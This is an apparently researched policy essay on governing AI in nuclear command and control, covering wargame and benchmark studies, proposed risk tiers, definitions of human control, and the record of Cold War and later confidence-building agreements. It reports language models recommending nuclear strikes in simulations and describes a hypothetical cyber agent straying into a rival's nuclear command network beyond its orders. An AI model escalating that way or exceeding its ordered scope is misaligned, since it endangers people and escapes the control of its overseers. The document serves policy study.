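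Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The 95 per cent figure reflects the game's rules as much as the models' behaviour. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear fighting also damaged both sides' forces, but a model could often expect to gain ground by escalating further than its opponent, an assurance real leaders do not have. With only 21 games, the study is better evidence that these models can reason their way to nuclear use than of how often they would.

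#### Larger and simpler tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), published in August 2026, was a much larger study and had very different results. Jensen, Reynolds and their colleagues worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, a company that has built military decision software for the US government. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

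In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that involved threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and actual use stayed below 2 per cent for every model. The combined rate also varied with the country being advised, averaging 31 per cent across models for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this difference bias, since the models may be reflecting countries' different nuclear doctrines.

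The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often. The study has no human answers for comparison, and its format left out options a real adviser might suggest, such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

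Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language used can also affect a model's advice. Nine models advised a country with a nuclear monopoly in the last round of a board game, when a strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones, with 30 runs in each language. Five of the other models recommended a strike in most runs whatever the language. The game was deliberately amoral, so these rates don't transfer to a real crisis. The tests covered English, Japanese, French and Portuguese but not Chinese or Russian, so they don't show whether Washington, Beijing and Moscow would get different results from the same model.

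Negotiators could not take a probability for a risk ranking from these results. One could cite the 95 per cent from Payne's games and another the under 2 per cent from Jensen's questions, and both would be accurate, but the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Even the 380,000 answers, spread over eight models, are only about an eighth of the three million trials needed to show a one-in-a-million failure rate.

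The experiments support some testing duties for higher tiers. Before a model advised anyone in a crisis, its owners could ask it the same question many times, vary the country, the language and the deadline, and record how often the advice changed. States could adopt this duty without agreeing on what results to expect. They would still have to decide how much inconsistency to allow, which Jensen and colleagues do not try to do.

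### Agreeing on an order without agreeing on numbers

Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons without first estimating how likely software was to start a nuclear war. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl proposes that the United States and China also pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications. That pledge would put some cyber agents in the top tier, whether their yearly probability of causing a crisis was 0.01 or 0.0001.

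A more general rule would rank uses by their worst plausible consequence and consider likelihood only to break ties. In the invented example, State A and State B would both put the early-warning error first, the cyber agent second and the drone last, even if they still disagreed about probability. They would only have to agree on which outcome was worse, so they would not need a numerical scale.

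This rule would place the lightest duties on the drone, even though its 20 per cent chance of misidentifying a target each year makes it the most likely of the three to kill someone soon. The rule also still requires judgements about probability. An error in a fuel-delivery program could conceivably lead to a nuclear war, so officials would have to decide when a chain of events was too unlikely to count as "plausible". Even so, rivals should find it easier to agree on whether something is plausible at all than on whether its probability is 0.001 or 0.01.

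They could also settle the order one pair at a time. Both states rank the cyber agent above the drone even when they multiply probability by severity, so they could record that ranking and negotiate only over early warning. For disputed uses, a code could apply the stricter of the two proposed tiers. Each side could then try to restrict the technologies in which the other is strongest, but it would have to accept the same tier for its own systems. If China demanded the top tier for AI that tracks nuclear-armed submarines, for example, it would have to give up its own efforts to track American ones. This deterrent would be weaker where only one side had the technology.

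States could also rank their responses to a warning instead of the systems that produce it. RSIS (2026) suggests that crisis procedures should distinguish internal alerts, reversible steps to raise readiness, visible military movements, public signals and commitments to allies. A code could let officers check other sensors as soon as an AI system reported a launch, but require a person to confirm the report from a separate source before any forces moved. States could apply this rule without knowing how often the system was wrong. Rivals might still disagree about which steps were reversible. For example, a government can call its mobile missiles back to base after dispersing them, but a rival that sees them leave may think the government is preparing to fire.

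## Is human control a clear enough line around nuclear weapons?

The launch decision is the strongest candidate for a top tier. When Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" in 2024, both governments could easily see that this ruled out software giving the order. But Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes the order as the culmination of a process that involves many interdependent systems and may take weeks in one crisis and minutes in another. AI could affect the outcome at almost any point in that process while a person still made the decision.

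### From the sensor to the order

Suppose a satellite detects a burst of heat over a rival's missile field. The table shows how the warning would move through a hypothetical command system in which a person makes every formal decision. The last two columns compare the 2024 wording with the fuller 2022 pledge, which covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

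| Step | What AI could do | What a person still decides | Within the 2024 wording? | Within the 2022 wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classify the heat as a missile launch | Whether to pass on the warning | No | If "critical" |
| Assessment | Combine the warning with radar data and intelligence | How much confidence to report | No | If "critical" |
| Advice | Draft, rank or leave out options | What to recommend | No | If "critical" |
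| Decision | Nothing, if the state keeps its pledge | Whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission | Route the order and check that it is genuine | Whether to send it | No | If "critical" |
| Launch | Prepare and guide the weapon | Whether to carry out the order | No | If "critical" |

At the detection step, engineers must choose how sure the software has to be before it raises an alarm. Lowering this threshold makes the software less likely to miss a real attack but causes more false alarms. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note that fear of missing a stealthy, precise strike can push states to adopt AI faster. A country with few missiles might therefore choose a lower threshold than a country with many, and both could honestly claim that humans controlled any launch.

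Assessment is difficult to regulate because much of the information comes from outside NC3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that the American NC3 system alone has more than 200 separate components on the ground, in the air and in space. Many ordinary military networks and sensors also feed into it, or could. Shanahan mentions the image-recognition models in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and language models that help staff analyse a mission. A president could read an assessment without knowing that AI had produced part of it.

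The people who carry out orders matter too. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that armed forces are protected against a single mistake or illegal order partly because officers and soldiers can, in narrow circumstances, use their own judgement. If software replaced a missile crew, the president would still decide whether to launch, but there would be no crew to refuse the order. Torges expects leaders to resist such safeguards because they restrict the leaders' own power.

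Read literally, the 2024 wording would allow a modern version of the Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically gave launch authority to the lower-level official operating it. That official would have decided whether to fire, but a machine would have determined that an attack had taken place, that the leaders were out of reach, and that the official was now in charge. The 2022 wording would be much harder to reconcile with such a system, because the machine's conclusions would inform the decision.

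### How much AI the chain already contains

Experts disagree about how much AI nuclear command already uses. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) thought that parts of nuclear command already contained AI, mainly in early warning and signals processing. They may have been using a broader definition of AI, since an engineer could describe the same signal-processing program as AI or as ordinary statistics.

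The Pentagon does not seem to be rushing AI into nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that these operations are a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the Pentagon continues to work on uses such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack. These priorities are only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis and planning are also among the indirect routes that worry Shanahan.

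In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" but remain subordinate to human authority. Accelerating a decision is compatible with the 2024 pledge. It could help if the software collected data faster and leaders used the time saved to think, but it would do harm if everyone came to expect a faster answer.

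### What a person needs in order to refuse

States have described human control in more detail in the UN debate on autonomous weapons. According to Su and colleagues, they think operators need enough information about a weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's targets and duration, change its mission and switch it off. By analogy, an officer in a warning centre would need to know what the software had detected, and have another source to compare it with and the time and authority to reject its conclusion. The analogy fails after launch because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

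Nuclear-armed states have not agreed on these conditions even for conventional weapons. Russia rejects the term "meaningful" control and any discussion of degrees of human involvement, while Britain thinks the right degree depends on the context. The United States prefers the term human "judgement" for conventional weapons. Its 2022 nuclear policy was stricter and required a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to starting or ending nuclear use.

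Stanislav Petrov met most of these conditions during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says he discounted the alert from the Oko satellite system and did not report it up the chain of command. He knew that Oko was new and untested, and he had time to doubt it. The Center suggests that an officer using a modern AI system might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once and have to acknowledge each one.

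Petrov doubted the warning partly because Oko had no track record. A system that had worked well for 20 years would deserve more trust, but its operators would have had little practice in overruling it. Successful testing could therefore make automation bias worse. Petrov's is also a single case, so it shows that a person can override a false warning but not how often people would.

Shanahan expects automation bias to be particularly dangerous when time is short, information is ambiguous and stress is extreme. Almost any nuclear warning would involve all three. He does not estimate how often officers would accept a wrong answer. Exercises could provide some evidence, but he points out that no current simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

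#### How one error can make another believable

Even an officer without automation bias can be misled if AI has also shaped the background information. In an invented example, a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. If the probability of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 1,000,000, the probability that an alarm is real is:

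(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.09

An alarm would therefore be false about 91 per cent of the time, even though the system is extremely reliable. In a severe crisis, when the daily probability of an attack might be one in 1,000, the same calculation gives a 99 per cent chance that an alarm is real.

Now suppose an AI program has misread a military exercise as preparation for war. Officers who believe its report raise their estimate of the probability of an attack from one in 1,000,000 to one in 1,000. If the warning system then gives a false alarm, they would correctly calculate from the wrong estimate that the attack was almost certainly real. They would have checked the alarm against the political situation, as Petrov's successors should, but the AI program would already have distorted their view of it.

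Shanahan's main concern in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) is similar. He argues that AI may pose the most consequential risks by changing what commanders believe and speeding up their decisions, rather than by having direct authority over nuclear weapons.

#### Half a minute to decide

Human control can also be too brief to be meaningful. During the conflict of May 2025, India attacked Pakistan with BrahMos cruise missiles, which used AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said officials had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI to speed up its response. A person could remain in the loop but have very little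 opportunity to disagree.

The United States and Russia have more warning time, but analysts describe both as able to launch before incoming warheads land. American officials have claimed that China may be moving towards the same posture. Su and colleagues suggest that the danger of relying on AI-generated warnings in such cases could provide an opening for negotiations. A promise not to launch on warning alone would protect human judgement more directly than a rule about software, because leaders would have time to check whether the warning was true. But it would require more of governments, which seem to be holding on to these postures more firmly.

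### Proposals for a fuller line

In a March 2025 SIPRI paper, Su and colleagues propose that states go beyond the idea of a "human in the loop" by discussing the precise degree of human control they require and setting red lines for both the type and the extent of AI in nuclear systems. The October 2025 report adds that national regulators could hold AI in nuclear systems to stricter standards, even in classified settings, and cites the risk levels in the EU's AI Act as a model. Each state would then run its own tier scheme, so two rivals could still classify the same software differently.

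Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 by Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, extends human control to cyberattacks. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks by the US or China on the other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

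Colin Kahl earlier proposed a stricter rule, under which the United States and China would pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. His pledge would forbid a commander from ordering an AI agent to disable a rival's nuclear communications, while Sisson's rule would allow it because a human had started the attack. The victim might not be able to tell whether a person had approved the intrusion, since it would look much the same either way. Kahl's pledge is therefore a better candidate for the top tier, though it would not cover human hackers working without AI, who could cause just as much alarm.

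Sisson's rule also becomes unclear when an order is broad. Suppose a commander tells an agent to disrupt a rival's air defences, and the agent follows a shared network into the nuclear command system. A person started the operation but did not choose to attack that system. A code could require human approval for each network the agent enters, or technical limits that keep it out of some networks. Neither would be easy to guarantee. Shanahan warns that enforcing prohibitions on an advanced AI agent is far harder than directing it towards a task.

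#### A shared definition

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. One government might decide that an officer who approves an alert within ten seconds is exercising control, while another might require confirmation from a separate sensor. A useful definition would have to specify what the officer knows, how long they have to decide, and what happens if they refuse. A minimum decision time would be the easiest part to write, but a figure that suited the United States and China could be physically impossible for India and Pakistan.

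#### A hotline for AI incidents

Jiang worries that automated cyber systems could respond to each other too quickly for people to intervene. His proposed military hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who has doubts about the existing hotline and notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" incident in February 2023. She thinks China's leaders may need days to decide on a response before their officials will talk.

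A hotline message would also be hard to believe on its own, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the same excuse. It would be more credible if the caller shut down the agent and offered technical evidence of the fault. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when The Straits Times reported on them, shortly before Trump and Xi met in September. But at that meeting they agreed to set up the channel for "SI incidents". If it covers military systems, it could do much of what Jiang wants from a hotline.

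### Four tiers inside the nuclear domain

A code could keep the launch decision in the top tier and write separate rules for other nuclear uses, so that "human control" did not have to cover all of them. The tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Examples | Possible duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch decision | AI that authorises a launch or transfers launch authority | Prohibition |
| 2. Warning and advice | Missile classifiers; software that ranks options | Confirmation from a separate source; disclosure of AI's role; authority to reject its output |
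| 3. Communications | Rerouting messages; detecting intrusions | Testing; a manual backup; no ability to write or alter orders |
| 4. Maintenance | Predicting when parts will fail | Ordinary testing |

The top and bottom tiers should cause the least dispute. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, considers automated retaliatory launch highly risky and says states should avoid it. A presenter at the FAS workshops described logistics and predictive maintenance as low-risk, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also lists maintenance among AI's useful roles. Errors in these low-risk uses could still matter. For example, a program that wrongly found a fault in every missile of one type might make a government doubt that it could retaliate.

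Experts disagree more about uses in the middle of the risk range. NTI considers decision-support tools and more reliable communications relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, though it wants more research on both. Shanahan considers today's language models too brittle and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. These judgements would put similar software in different risk tiers.

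The time available to check an AI system's output may be a better boundary than the system's function. Presenters at the FAS workshops were less concerned about outputs that people could check without time pressure than about outputs that supported a rapid decision and that nobody could validate. By that standard, software that helped staff review a war plan over several months could belong in a low tier, but the same software would move to Tier 2 if it ranked options as missiles approached.

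Communications software could also move to a higher risk tier. A program that reroutes messages may carry both the warning to a leader and the order to a missile crew. If it delayed a correction from a warning centre, the leader might make a decision based on an alarm that officers already knew was false. A manual backup would reduce this danger only if officers noticed the delay in time to use it.

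### When one system serves two kinds of war

These tiers assume that officials can tell which software is nuclear, which is often difficult with dual-capable systems. For example, an update meant to help American early-warning satellites track conventional missiles could also change how their software reports a nuclear strike. In China, each military theatre's joint headquarters probably collects and analyses data from a network that includes early-warning satellites and radars for detecting stealth aircraft and cruise missiles.

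A code could put every dual-capable system in the tier that fits its most dangerous use. This cautious approach would bring a large part of conventional surveillance into Tier 2, and armed forces would probably refuse to accept that. Classifying systems by their current use would be less burdensome, but a system could change tier within seconds and no rival would notice. Separating nuclear and conventional networks, as Crawford recommends, would avoid the problem, but a state would have to duplicate equipment and cut many of the connections its nuclear forces now rely on.

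Applying the stricter duties at the point where information enters the nuclear chain may be more practical. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options. A code could extend this requirement to other kinds of AI. An image classifier would remain in a lower tier while it served a conventional headquarters, but anyone sending its findings to a nuclear warning centre would have to label them and have a person check them against another source. Each state could do this without separating its networks, although its rivals would have to take its word that it was complying.

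A pledge on nuclear launch decisions would not reduce the danger of attacks on dual-capable systems. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but Su and colleagues report that its AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine could have endorsed the strictest pledge on launch decisions and still carried out these strikes. To cover them, a code would have to restrict conventional attacks on nuclear forces, and a country under attack by a nuclear-armed state would have good reason to reject that restriction.

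Weapons that carry warheads raise a similar problem. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, none of which is thought to be operational yet. They add that the ban might need to cover every dual-capable platform, or states could evade it by calling their weapons conventional. That would also restrict autonomous aircraft and underwater vehicles that could carry nuclear weapons but normally do not. A narrower ban would probably attract more support, though other states would find it harder to tell whether a particular vehicle was covered.

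### Whether to leave the line where it is

The main argument for the narrow line is that rivals accept it. Russia has not joined the pledges, but the commander of its strategic missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Su and colleagues think that all five nuclear-armed members of the NPT broadly accept the principle as an implicit norm. The word "currently" in the commander's statement is a reason to seek an explicit promise soon, before better technology makes automation more attractive.

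The line also rules out something governments might want. Automation could make a nuclear threat more believable, because the leaders making the threat could not back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public, using a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons against countries that came to Estonia's aid. They concluded that the risk of states automating launches for coercion is worth taking seriously. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own version of Dead Hand. A promise not to build such a system therefore has some value, even if nobody is known to be building one now.

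War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that, after Trump and Xi met in September 2026, China's account said that "AI must be kept under human control". That wording covers far more than the 2024 statement, but it does not single out any decision that software must never make. The 2024 statement would be more useful to an official deciding whether a particular system broke the rule.

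Critics of the narrow line think it gives false comfort. Saltini and Pan call commitments to human control "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and governance frameworks accompany them. Some officials from non-nuclear states have privately raised a different worry, that insisting on human control may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Su and colleagues trace the missing nuclear clause in the Political Declaration to such doubts.

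The critics are right that the pledge leaves most of the chain uncovered, but this is a better reason to add rules than to rewrite the existing one. If negotiators tried to fit warning software, cyberattacks and dual-capable satellites into the phrase "human control", they could lose the agreement they already have on the launch decision. They could instead keep the 2024 sentence as the top tier and negotiate the lower tiers separately, starting with disclosure and independent confirmation of warnings. Governments might still lose interest once they had agreed on the easiest rule. Former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describe the 2024 agreement as only a starting point, but the United States and China have not yet said publicly how it applies to the software used to warn a president of an attack.

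## Which voluntary arrangements between military rivals have lasted?

Military rivals have been making limited promises to each other since the Cold War, long before the 2024 pledge on nuclear launch decisions. Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals*, traces the practice to the 1960s, when crises over Berlin and Cuba led Washington and Moscow to look for ways to control later ones. They started with small steps, such as the hotline between the White House and the Kremlin. Ashford calls such measures a successful part of American strategy, which is a fair description of some of them.

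Seven later arrangements cover much of the range. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 and an agreement on missile launches in 1988. They also withdrew many of their smaller nuclear weapons in 1991–92. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites. The Vienna Document covers military transparency in Europe, and the Hague Code of Conduct covers ballistic missiles. The European Union's code for outer space failed before any state could join it.

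States entered all of these by choice, but the two US–Soviet agreements and the India–Pakistan one are legally binding. The Vienna Document is politically binding, meaning governments have formally promised to follow it but a breach has no legal consequences. The withdrawals and the Hague Code created no legal obligations, and the space code would not have created any either.

An arrangement can also last only on paper. Officials may stop holding the meetings it requires, or they may keep meeting while ship and aircraft crews behave as badly as before.

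### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and each side's aircraft made mock attacks on the other's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. That May a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex, killing everyone on board, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Moscow did not accept the invitation until November 1970. The negotiations then took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs who kept the discussion practical and away from political publicity.

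The agreement governs specific acts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and keep a safe distance when watching its vessels. They may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots must take great care when approaching ships and aircraft, and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side usually gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger shipping or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

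The agreement does not specify how close the two navies may come to each other. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it was possible only because Soviet negotiators accepted the American position that it should describe general conduct instead of setting distances. This left room for disputes, but the agreement also created ways to raise them. Each navy complains through the other's attaché in its capital, and delegations meet every year to review what has happened.

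#### The 1980 complaints

This procedure faced a hard test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy sent a landing ship, the USS Harlan County, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the United States alleged six violations between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed later that month.

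Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. Pentagon officials had already considered delaying it or moving it to a neutral city because of Afghanistan. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, opposed a delay, arguing that the Soviet side could treat it as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed to seek redress for violations like these. His view prevailed, and the American delegation went to Moscow.

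The Americans showed their disapproval by declining to hold lavish social events outside the capital, but the talks remained cordial. Soviet delegates had toured New York and Newport in 1979. In 1981 their hosts took them to the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop in Virginia.

In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". He added that, after hearing Soviet complaints, the United States had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Two years later he said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman ran one of the two navies and gave no figures in these remarks, so they are weaker evidence than a count of incidents. His admission that American crews had also changed their behaviour makes his account more believable.

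The 1972 agreement applied only to the high seas, so it did not cover an incident in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped an American cruiser and destroyer in the Black Sea. The American ships were in Soviet territorial waters, where they claimed a right of innocent passage. The two governments had to deal with that dispute separately, in a joint statement the following year.

#### From the Donald Cook to the war in Ukraine

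In April 2016 Russian attack jets repeatedly flew close to the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, once at an estimated 30 feet. Two months later the United States and Russia met and reaffirmed their Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA), as Stars and Stripes reported in *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). The complaints procedure was therefore still working even though the conduct it was supposed to restrain had become more aggressive. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) lists close Russian intercepts among the subjects that such reviews cover.

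The US and Russian navies met in Washington in 2019, cancelled the 2020 session because of the pandemic, and met in Moscow in May 2021, according to Space War's *US Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea*. Nine months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In May 2022, Winkler thought the war could justify withdrawing from such agreements, but argued that negotiators had designed them for periods like this, when a commander's mistake might look like an act of war.

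The naval agreement is separate from New START, so the treaty's expiry in February 2026 did not affect it. The same day, Washington announced that the two countries would resume high-level military contacts, as Crane reported in *US and Russia agree to restart military-to-military talks*. Those contacts could make the naval reviews easier to hold, but Washington did not mention the reviews in its announcement. Russia still sees some value in the model, since it offered Denmark a similar agreement covering the high seas and the airspace above them. Denmark declined, according to an October 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

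Technology has also opened a gap in the 1972 agreement, which defines an aircraft as a "manned" craft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then collided with it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* says that dumping fuel and flying in front of the drone would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The negotiators had no reason to think in 1972 that the word "manned" would matter. A code that ties its tiers to current kinds of AI could develop similar gaps much sooner.

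### Notice before a missile launch

A ballistic missile test can look like the start of an attack, at least for the first few minutes. On 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communication offices in the two capitals that operate around the clock. Either side can ask for consultations about problems, but the agreement has no annual review, unlike the one between the navies.

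Compliance is easy to check because early-warning satellites detect large missile launches within minutes. Announcing a test in advance also reveals little that the other side would not soon learn.

The 1988 launch-notification agreement survived Russia's suspension of its participation in New START in February 2023. Russia said after the suspension that it would continue to send launch notices. In March a deputy foreign minister appeared to say that all notifications had stopped, but he clarified a day later that those under the 1988 agreement would continue. In November 2024 Russia also used the risk-reduction channel to warn Washington, though only about half an hour before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The 1988 agreement probably didn't require this notice, because the missile was of intermediate range.

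When New START expired, the United States and Russia lost its inspections and data exchanges on their forces, but they still had to announce missile launches. These announcements give warning officers some help with individual missiles but do not limit how many missiles either side builds.

A notice also has to reach the right person. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and reported a possible missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. Officers then concluded that the rocket was no threat. An automated warning classifier could make the same mistake if nobody entered the notice into its data.

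#### The Hague Code

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extends launch notices to a much larger group of more than 140 subscribing states. They promise to exercise restraint in developing and testing ballistic missiles, to declare their missile and space-launch policies each year, and to announce launches in advance. Austria distributes the information, and subscribers meet each year in Vienna. They can discuss a missing notice there, but the Code has no procedure for investigating a complaint or ruling on it.

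Russia suspended its notices under the Code in 2008, objecting that the United States was not providing any. In 2010 the United States announced that it would start giving notice of most of its launches. The Code survived several years in which at least one of the two states with the largest missile forces was not keeping one of its central promises. It does not address the use of missiles in war, so Russia could remain a subscriber while firing them at Ukrainian cities.

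The Code was still operating in 2026. Its subscribers include the United States, Russia, Britain, France and, since 2016, India, but not China, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. When China tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, its third such test according to Perry World House, neither the Code nor the 1988 agreement obliged it to warn anyone. China has nonetheless accepted launch notification in some cases. It has had a bilateral notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and it gave the United States some warning of its Pacific test in 2024.

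The Code, Crawford's model for her rules on nuclear command, shows that many states will sign such a text and that its institutions can last more than 20 years. It is less encouraging about the states that matter most for nuclear risk in Asia. Crawford reports that too few nuclear-armed states have active confidence-building measures, and that the International Institute for Strategic Studies found signs of "fatigue" with such measures in many of these states.

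### India's and Pakistan's lists

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. To make this workable, each government every 1 January gives the other a list of its installations with their latitude and longitude. They first exchanged lists in 1992.

The agreement covers places such as reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material, but it does not clearly protect the military headquarters that would command nuclear weapons. It has no inspections and no body that hears complaints. Each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving a facility off the first list, but neither could do much beyond raising the matter through diplomats.

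Even so, the exchange has been remarkably regular. India and Pakistan exchanged lists on 1 January 2002, while their armies were massing on the border after an attack on India's parliament. The fighting of May 2025 was another severe test. According to Perry World House, it quickly grew to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Rumours spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, but India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation leak. The two governments still exchanged lists on 1 January 2026.

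Neither country is known to have attacked a listed site, but this doesn't show that the agreement restrained them. Either might have refrained anyway, since radioactive fallout could spread across the border. The two countries may find it easy to keep exchanging lists because doing so requires little of them. The agreement did not prevent the strike on the air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres.

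### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document developed from the Helsinki conference of 1975, where 35 states agreed to exchange information, notify each other of certain military activities and observe them. Puscas dates the diplomatic use of the term "confidence-building measures" to that conference. The Vienna Document of 1990 went much further, and governments have updated it several times, most recently in 2011. Fifty-seven states take part through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

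Each year, they share data on their troops and major equipment. They accept a limited number of inspections and announce large exercises 42 days in advance. They must give notice of any exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops or a set number of tanks, armoured vehicles or guns. The threshold for inviting observers is usually 13,000 troops. If a state sees unusual military activity, it can demand an explanation within 48 hours and then call a meeting.

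The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) notes that the document contains no rules for encounters between ships and aircraft comparable to those in the 1972 naval agreement.

The Vienna Document's thresholds became a source of suspicion. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just below the number that would have required them to invite observers on the document's terms. NATO governments thought the real number was much higher. Russia also often used an exception for exercises that begin without advance notice to the troops involved. Risk tiers with numerical boundaries could encourage the same behaviour. If a stricter duty applied to drones that could fly unsupervised for more than an hour, a government might build one that flew for 59 minutes.

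The document's decisive test came in February 2022, when Ukraine used its procedure to demand that Russia explain the forces gathered around Ukraine's borders. Russia did not explain within the 48 hours allowed, and it invaded on 24 February. The procedure worked to the extent that it exposed Russia's unwillingness to explain itself, but it could not reassure Ukraine because the build-up was not a misunderstanding.

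Russia later stopped supplying its annual data, so the document no longer provides reliable information about Russia's armed forces, the ones that most worry the rest of Europe. Other states still use it in 2026. Belarus invited observers to the Zapad exercise in 2025, and American officers attended.

### Withdrawals without a treaty

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons (those for use on or near a battlefield) from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. These commitments are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

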